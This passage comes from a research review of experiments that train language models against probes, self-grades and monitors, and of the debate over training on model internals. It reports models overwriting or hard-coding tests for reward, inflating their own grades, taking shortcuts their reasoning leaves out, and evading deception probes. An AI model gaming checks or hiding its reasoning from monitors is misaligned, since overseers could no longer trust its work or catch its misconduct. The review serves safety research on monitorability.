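| Ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model gave 23 toxic replies before training, so all three versions of the training changed its behavior. The probes used for training still worked afterwards, with an AUC of about 0.98. Surprisingly, probes did worst on the model trained without one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate replies by a probe's standard strengthens the features that the probe detects.

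The evidence for this is thin. Each condition had only one run, and the best and worst toxicity results differ by four replies. The text classifier also graded the final test, which favored the model trained on the classifier's choices.

Their second method passed the gradient through the probe. They fine-tuned the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity reading as a penalty to the loss, which training reduces. They hoped the model would learn from the text without becoming more toxic. The number of toxic replies out of 100 rose from 22 to 38 with ordinary fine-tuning, and still rose to 35 with the penalty. The AUC of the probes used in the penalty fell slightly, from 0.97 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 0.95, while newly fitted probes still scored between 0.96 and 0.97.

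In this second experiment, the probes lost a little accuracy and the behavior barely improved, as one would expect if the gradient partly changed the activations instead of the replies. But the two methods also differed in their data and in what they rewarded, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the gradient.

### Penalizing cheating on programming tests

*Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, examines a model, Qwen3-4B, that could earn its reward by cheating. The model solved programming problems and received a reward if its code passed a set of tests, but a flaw in the setup let it replace the testing function with its own. Before training, it tried this in only 0.09 percent of answers. When trained with the flaw in place, the model discovered it within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated on 79 percent of test problems.

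The researchers then tried several monitors. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, they either applied a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or removed the answer from the update (screening). One monitor was a probe fitted to the untrained model's activations, with no gradient passing through it. They ran each setup three times.

The penalty from the probe worked in all three runs. Each run produced at most three cheating answers during training, and the final models did not cheat. The probe classified only about 80 percent of answers correctly, yet it worked better than an artificial monitor that gave the true label 90 percent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. With the artificial monitor, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent.

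*Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may detect an early sign of cheating, such as a plan, but does not test this. Part of the explanation may be that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors, because wrongly penalizing an honest solution slows learning, while missing a cheating answer rewards the cheating. A language model used as a judge showed the same pattern. It was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of the cheating, and its penalty still protected against cheating, although coding performance was much weaker.

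A missed cheat also does more damage on some problems than on others. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem, here 16. It strengthens each answer according to its advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and the penalty reduces a detected cheat's reward to 0. An undetected cheat still earns 1. If a problem is too hard for the model, a group of 16 answers might contain one undetected cheat and 15 answers that earn 0. The average is then 1/16 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the cheat has an advantage of 3.9. If 12 of the other 15 answers solve the problem honestly, the same cheat has an advantage of only 0.5. An undetected cheat therefore has about eight times as much influence on training when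 the model can't solve the problem honestly. This fits one of the failed runs, in which a few undetected cheats around step 50 caused a jump in the average reward for cheating.

Screening was less reliable. With the probe as the monitor, one of three runs learned to cheat. More than half of the answers in that run eventually went unused, so each undetected cheat had more influence on training. Across the runs that learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while it changed little in the others. Either monitor evasion or ordinary drift could explain the drop, and there were too few runs to tell which.

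*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 conference paper, reports more failures in the same kind of coding task. Even highly accurate probes and judges had systematic flaws that models could learn to exploit. Monitors suppressed cheating better when they gave the model more information to learn from, but models also evaded these monitors more often. Adding easier problems could reduce cheating, as the calculation above would predict. Better-designed monitors cut cheating from 70–100 percent to zero in two other tasks, one involving flattery in medical conversations and the other invented facts in biographies.

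### A probe as the whole reward

In the coding experiments, the reward still came mostly from passing tests. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) removed the task reward altogether, and the result was much worse. The study was a small Stanford course project that used a half-billion-parameter model, one arithmetic task and one run from each of two starting points.

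The task was to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equaled a target. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether its answer would be correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's estimate the only reward. They ran the probe on a reference copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest version each round. No gradient passed through the copy, so this was roughly a detached reward with a short delay. A program checked the answers, but only to record the true accuracy.

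One run started from a model already trained on real correctness, and the other from a model trained only to imitate worked examples.

| Training step | Probe reading, after correctness training | Accuracy | Probe reading, after imitation only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
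| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The failure came mainly from the text. Correct answers in the probe's training data tended to use orderly, step-by-step phrasing, and the probe had learned to respond partly to that. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted several such features in each answer. At least three appeared in 15 percent of answers from a model trained on real correctness, but they appeared in every answer from the second probe-trained model, so its phrasing no longer indicated whether the arithmetic was right.

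They also argue that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the network. Before probe training, pushing the activations along that direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After training, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the push along the probe's direction than with the random push. This is weak evidence, because most of that gap came from the random push lowering accuracy. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7 to 25.3 percent, in a test with 97 starting points.

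Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's reading by the checking program's score, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 however high the reading was. Accuracy ended at 61.7 percent, close to the 60.7 percent from training on the checking program's score alone. This works only if the designers can already check the answers, but a probe reward would be most useful for tasks where they can't.

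### Grades that the model writes itself

Africa and Ting rewarded two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, according to the grades the models gave themselves. Each model trained for 500 rounds on sentiment classification, simple arithmetic and one-sentence summaries, with no gradient passing through the reward.

To separate ordinary overconfidence from the effect of the reward, Africa and Ting included a control in which the model still graded itself but its reward came from an outside score. On summaries, the model's grades exceeded its measured accuracy by about 0.55 in the control and by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward. Tying the reward to the grades therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

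The control showed almost no inflation, or even slight underconfidence, on arithmetic and sentiment. Rewarding the grade produced inflation on these tasks too, though only about 0.20 on sentiment. Africa and Ting suggest that early in training, a guaranteed top grade is more attractive on tasks where success is uncertain. The scores for summaries also warrant some caution because they measured overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words would have scored low.

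The model may have kept the same internal estimate of how good its work was and just learned to write a high number, so inflated grades don't show that it had lost track of the quality.

### Confidence and majority answers

Rewards for a model's own confidence often improve its answers at first. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. GRPO used the model's self-certainty, as a detached reward, in place of a score for correctness. These are the percentages of problems solved afterwards:

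| Training reward | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting what code outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding matches to real answers on mathematics, and better on code, even though no training problems involved code. The third row shows a related method, which samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also trained models this way, recomputing the majority answers as the model changed. The method should help as long as a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer.

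Later work found that the gains do not last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five self-produced rewards, including majority agreement and self-certainty. Early on, training on the majority reward matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all settings led to decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

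The form of the collapse depended on which measure was rewarded. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer favored short answers, because each additional word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewarding majority agreement or self-certainty led to a slower decline.

He and colleagues explain the common pattern as "sharpening", in which training makes the model's existing preferences stronger. With a KL penalty of weight β, measured from the current model, the best policy for the majority reward raises the probability of the most common answer from p to

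p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Whether the answer is right appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent of the time. If training reached the best policy in each round, the results would be:

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
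| 3 | 93% | 4% |

If the right answer had started at 40 percent, the same process would have raised it to 93 percent. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the model's initial top answer still approaches 1 if it remains the top answer and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three of them.

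Sharpening also affects problems outside the training set. After training on each of six problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, the model still began to solve two other problems it had previously failed. This shows that training on wrong answers can have useful effects. But the two test problems were favorable cases, because the same reward had already corrected them when the model trained on them directly.

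Sharpening alone does not explain why a model sometimes ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and its preference between them is

z = u + λv.

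Here u is specific to that problem, v is a bias that all the problems share, and λ is the strength of that bias. With N problems, each u gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v gets a contribution from every problem. More problems therefore slow down the sharpening of individual answers, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. If the bias grows large enough, it overrides the individual preferences.

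In simulations with three sampled answers per problem, Ding found that collapse begins when λ²·N·G reaches about 2.6, where N is the number of problems and G is larger for less confident models. If λ is 0.1, a model that initially gives its preferred answer 62 percent of the time collapses at about 500 problems, and one that starts at 73 percent collapses at about 4,500. Above 79 percent, a small shared bias shrinks and the model does not collapse, however many problems there are. Ding also trained a small transformer whose design ruled out a shared bias, and it collapsed only after Ding restored the shared direction. The formula predicted the risk less well in real networks, partly because their representations changed during training.

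Some collapsed models still worked out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on majority agreement in science. The problems were to find a mass of sugar and the top speed of a wheel. Both times, the written reasoning reached the right result, but the final answer was 0. Every sampled answer was 0, so the reward was at its maximum. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sound reasoning followed by a final answer of 0. At least in these examples, training had changed the reported answer, but the models could still find the right one.

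Rising average confidence can also hide variation within an answer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that self-certainty varied more from word to word late in training. In one case, average self-certainty rose from 93.7 at the best point in training to 101.6 at the end, but the model's answer was wrong even after repeated checking. *Co-rewarding* reduced collapse by comparing answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, so agreement within one set was no longer enough to earn the reward.

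### Does easier good behavior explain the results?

One possible explanation for these mixed results is that training leaves the representation intact when better behavior is easy to find, because the model can lower the probe's reading by behaving better. When the task rewards the behavior the probe detects, the model would lose that reward by behaving better, so training may change the representation instead.

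The successful cases fit this well. A model that doubts a claim can withdraw it without knowing the truth. Gemma properly withdrew 36 percent of the false claims that the monitoring probes caught and corrected 22 percent. In the toxicity experiment, 77 of 100 replies were already acceptable before preference training. Qwen3-4B almost never cheated at the start, so the penalty only had to keep cheating rare.

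The other half of the explanation has less support here. The clearest conflict between a task and a probe is imitating toxic comments while avoiding toxic activations. In that case, the behavior hardly improved, but the probes lost only a little accuracy. More direct conflicts can have a larger effect. Earlier work that Wehner and Fritz review found that models can learn to escape a probe when they are rewarded directly for doing so.

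Yeung and Ramaswamy's result does not fit either half. Their reward did not favor wrong arithmetic, and their first model started with 57 percent of its answers correct, but it still collapsed. Better arithmetic was possible but took more learning than better phrasing. The outcome may therefore depend on how the wanted behavior compares with the easiest behavior that produces the same reading. This also fits the self-grading results, since writing a high grade is easier than writing a better summary, and the results with confidence rewards, which help when confidence correlates with correctness and do harm when it does not.

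This broader explanation is circular if the only evidence that something was easy is that training found it. The starting rates provide a partial check. In the arithmetic experiment, the model that began with 57 percent accuracy held steady for about 30 steps, while the one that began with 30 percent declined immediately. But the probe was fitted to answers from the first model, so it may also have been more accurate on that model.

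Differences in what the probe read explain the results less well. Prasad and colleagues succeeded with a frozen copy, while Yeung and Ramaswamy failed with one they kept updating. But that failure came largely from phrasing, which a permanently frozen copy could also have misjudged. Fel and colleagues' long run against a frozen copy also ended in text that the probe rated too highly. The number of training steps does not explain the difference either, because the arithmetic models collapsed within 100 steps and Gemma remained stable for 360. Gemma's much larger size and its separate scores for legibility and relevance could have helped.

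Most of these experiments never rewarded a change in activations that left the output the same. Their main failures appeared in the outputs, as empty phrasing, inflated grades or identical answers, which the experimenters could see once they had an independent measure of quality. The fall in monitor accuracy during some of the coding runs is a possible exception. To check, researchers would need to run the untrained model on the text from those runs and see whether the original probe makes the same mistakes.

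## Does an independent check survive?

Developers won't always have an independent measure of quality like the ones that revealed the failures in the arithmetic and self-grading experiments. If a model advises people on questions nobody can check, or behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, its answers may look the same whether or not it is honest. A probe might distinguish these cases, unless training on that probe or a similar one has already taught the model to pass it.

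### Keeping a detector out of training

Machine-learning researchers normally set some data aside as a test set. A model that has trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers, so its score no longer shows how well it will do on new questions. Some people, including Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a similar test of a model's honesty.

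One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a February 2026 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that a model's activations matter more than other measures because they come earliest in the chain of causes that leads to its behavior. Developers who train only on behavior can still check the step before it, the model's written reasoning, and then the activations before that. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, they have nothing earlier to check.

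The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a less restrictive rule. Developers may train on some measures of alignment if they hold others back and avoid training on anything remotely similar to those. A developer could therefore train on a probe and keep the written reasoning as a check, or do the reverse.

Developers can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several ways this can happen ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers). One involves honeypots, staged situations where a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. If training data contains situations that superficially resemble honeypots, the model may get better at recognizing tests.

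The damage also depends on what the check is for. OpenAI once accidentally graded a model's written reasoning during training, and Redwood assessed the consequences in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, so a monitor could still catch one. But the training might have stopped the model from mentioning misaligned goals, so their absence from its reasoning was weaker evidence that it had none.

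### Detectors that fail together

Kokotajlo's rule is hard to apply because two detectors can look different and still miss the same things. Suppose a model tells 200 lies in a set of labeled answers. The probe used in training misses 20 of them, and a second probe that the developers hold back misses the same 20. Training then removes every lie that the first probe catches and changes nothing else, so those 20 lies remain.

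| Lies that both probes miss | Held-out probe's success before training | Its success on the 20 remaining lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% |

In the last row, both probes rate the model as completely honest although it still lies. The held-out probe's overall accuracy before training is the same in every row, so the developers can't use it to predict this failure. They need to know how often the held-out probe catches lies that the first one misses. They can estimate this from labeled lies, but here they have only 20 relevant cases, and those cover only the kinds of lie that someone thought to include.

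Detectors can also start with different errors and then fail together, because training changes something they all depend on. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models to write Python functions and let them see the test case that would determine their score. Because of a penalty on length, hard-coding the expected result earned more reward than solving the problem. As the models learned to do this, the AUC of general deception probes, which had been fitted to other kinds of dishonesty, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Probes fitted after the training failed too. The models also described this kind of cheating as acceptable in 45 to 65 percent of responses, up from 10 to 40 percent before training, so they may have come to represent it as honest.

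A new probe fitted to this particular kind of cheating still detected it perfectly, so the agent's internal states still contained the information. But the researchers could find it only by using examples of that cheating. A general lie detector, kept in reserve to catch misconduct nobody had anticipated, would have missed it.

Like Bottman and Oblomkov, Taufeeque and colleagues observed drift even when no probe contributed to the reward, and adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift. This weakens the case against training on probes.

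### Nanda's case and the replies

Nanda argues that researchers should study the use of internals in training before anyone decides whether to forbid it. All training signals are proxies for what developers want, and training puts optimization pressure on all of them. By convention, developers train on behavior, avoid training on written reasoning and mostly ignore internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this division and thinks it should depend on experiments. Internals might also help specify goals that are hard to define from the outside, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching.

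He also questions how much there is to lose. In February 2026 he did not trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments as experimental. He expects the risk to depend on what the model is trained to do. Training it to stop adding unnecessary error handling to its code would probably harm a lie detector less than training it not to deceive.

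One commenter on Nanda's post doubts that developers would wait for the experiments, and expects AI companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. The commenter says that Anthropic originally trained on written reasoning. OpenAI, by the same account, published evidence that such training can hide misconduct, but kept using another method that affects the reasoning without showing that this method avoided the problem. The commenter thinks companies would also use a probe reward that seemed to stop models from cheating, even if they had no detector unaffected by the training to confirm the result.

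Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily test whether a method causes obfuscation. But he adds that to rule a method out, critics would also have to show that it fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks was useful. This leaves most of the burden of proof on the critics, which is what the commenter objected to. A company that profits from the method has little reason to look for this evidence itself.

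Nanda's other reassurance was that large companies were unlikely to train on internals soon, because changing their training systems to do so would be so troublesome. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most, and Nanda accepted that a probe reward with no gradient through the probe would be among the easier changes. Some critics were worried because they expected Goodfire, which developed Prasad and colleagues' method, to sell such methods to leading AI developers. Nanda did not think this was its main plan. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing the method. This makes the practical obstacle smaller, though it doesn't show that any leading developer trains on probes.

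### Replacing the probe afterward or during training

Nanda thinks developers who train a model against a fixed probe could probably fit a new one to the finished model. He says he does not know this, but some evidence supports it. New probes still worked after Wehner and Fritz's toxicity training, and Taufeeque and colleagues' new probe for cheating worked perfectly. In both cases, the new probes needed labeled examples of the behavior they were meant to find.

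Nanda worries more about refitting the probe during training, for instance every 100 steps. A model can escape a fixed probe by changing one encoding, after which the probe exerts little pressure. If developers keep refitting the probe, the model gains only from changes that the next probe can't detect either. Training might therefore produce representations that no simple probe can read. He expects refitting to make the training itself more effective, so developers would be tempted to do it.

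A commenter objects that Nanda accepts the first gamble but not the later ones. Training against a probe has three possible results:

- The model improves without changing its representations.
- It changes them, but a new probe can still read them.
- It changes them so much that a new probe fails.

Nanda is willing to accept the risk described in the last result once. If a new probe can track how the model then changes its representations, the commenter sees no reason to expect the next change to be worse. A model that has made one simple change will probably make another, so refitting the probe and continuing should be about as safe as starting was.

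Nanda answers that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether the model can be read at all, and will eventually make it unreadable. Both could be right, the commenter about each round and Nanda about the whole run. Suppose each refit carries an independent 5 percent chance that no later probe will work. After 20 refits, the chance that the model can no longer be probed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The result would be better if the model became honest early, because it would then have nothing to hide from later probes.

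The experiments don't settle the dispute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting probes during training made little difference to how often models became honest, but no gradient passed through their probes. Refitting did help in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where a gradient passed through the probe. Developers who use this design would need to keep other kinds of probe out of training, since the model is trained to succeed against the refitted one.

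### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

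Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, the totals would be:

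| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking more shortcuts than before, but counting only the shortcuts it mentioned would have shown a slight improvement, and counting suspicious words would have shown a large one.

A model might also stop mentioning a shortcut because the shortcut has become routine. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of the shortcut stayed roughly constant in that run. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from a single small run. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

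### How far written reasoning resembles activations

A model produces written reasoning and activations before it answers, and people check both for signs of misconduct that the answer doesn't show. Penalizing the model for these signs in either can make them disappear while the misconduct continues.

Training affects written reasoning and activations differently. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so a penalty directly makes the penalized words less likely, whereas a detached reward puts no such direct pressure on activations. Google's result therefore shows how easily a model can learn to write different text, which is also a risk with probe rewards. It gives little evidence that activations would change while the text stayed the same.

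If a model moves part of its reasoning from its written text into its activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find that part. If an encoding moves within the activations, developers may still detect it with a probe fitted to a different layer or different data. Losing written reasoning would also hurt human auditors more than losing a probe's readings, because anyone can read text without fitting a probe first.

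Written reasoning can also become less useful when nobody penalizes it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it was an imperfect and possibly fragile source of evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since models that can't easily control what their reasoning contains will find it hard to hide anything there. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control, which nobody knew when Google released it because a test for it did not yet exist.

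OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is less reassuring. Models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain changes in architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they do write. Measures of these two abilities don't perfectly predict how well a monitor will work, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

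Developers may be able to undo some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward uses no monitor or labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular detector. They tried it on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for three different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. The training also helped probes and text monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning was undamaged. However, reasoning can predict an answer well and still leave out the motive for it, so this training might restore a monitor's ability to catch harmful actions without restoring evidence about the model's goals.

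### Conditions for training on internals

*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, argues that developers can reasonably train on internals under certain conditions. It relies heavily on experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which some models evaded the probe by changing their text. Some presented cheating as good engineering, while others submitted a cheating solution and then openly admitted it. Honesty was more likely with a larger penalty for triggering the probe, and with a larger KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which rarely cheated or made elaborate excuses. With both penalties high enough, all four models in the experiments could become honest and still pass as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

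In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for harmful text that escaped a probe, so no honest answer earned a high reward. The model received no gradient through the probe. When they fed identical text through the original and trained models, about 30 percent of the evasion remained, which must have come from changes in the activations. Probes that scored each token separately were vulnerable, but probes that used the highest score in the text, or learned which tokens to attend to, were robust.

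Developers can check some of the conditions that follow from these results more easily than others:

| Condition | What developers can measure |
|---|---|
| No gradient passes through the probe | They can confirm this in the training code |
| Honest answers with a high reward are easy to find | They can sample answers before training, if they can recognize honest ones |
| Both penalties are large enough | They can set the penalties, but need labeled answers to see whether they work |
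| Detectors unlike the training probe stay out of training | They can compare errors on known misconduct, but can't rule out shared failures on other kinds |

The last condition is Kokotajlo's rule. The most direct test would be to train a spare copy of the model against one detector and see which other detectors stop working. The results would apply only to the misconduct and training method in that experiment, and a larger model might behave differently. The review favors probes over written reasoning as a training signal, partly because the evasions that Taufeeque and colleagues found are easy to spot by reading the model's text. Written reasoning is therefore the natural check to keep out of training, but it would become less reliable if OpenAI is right that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write.
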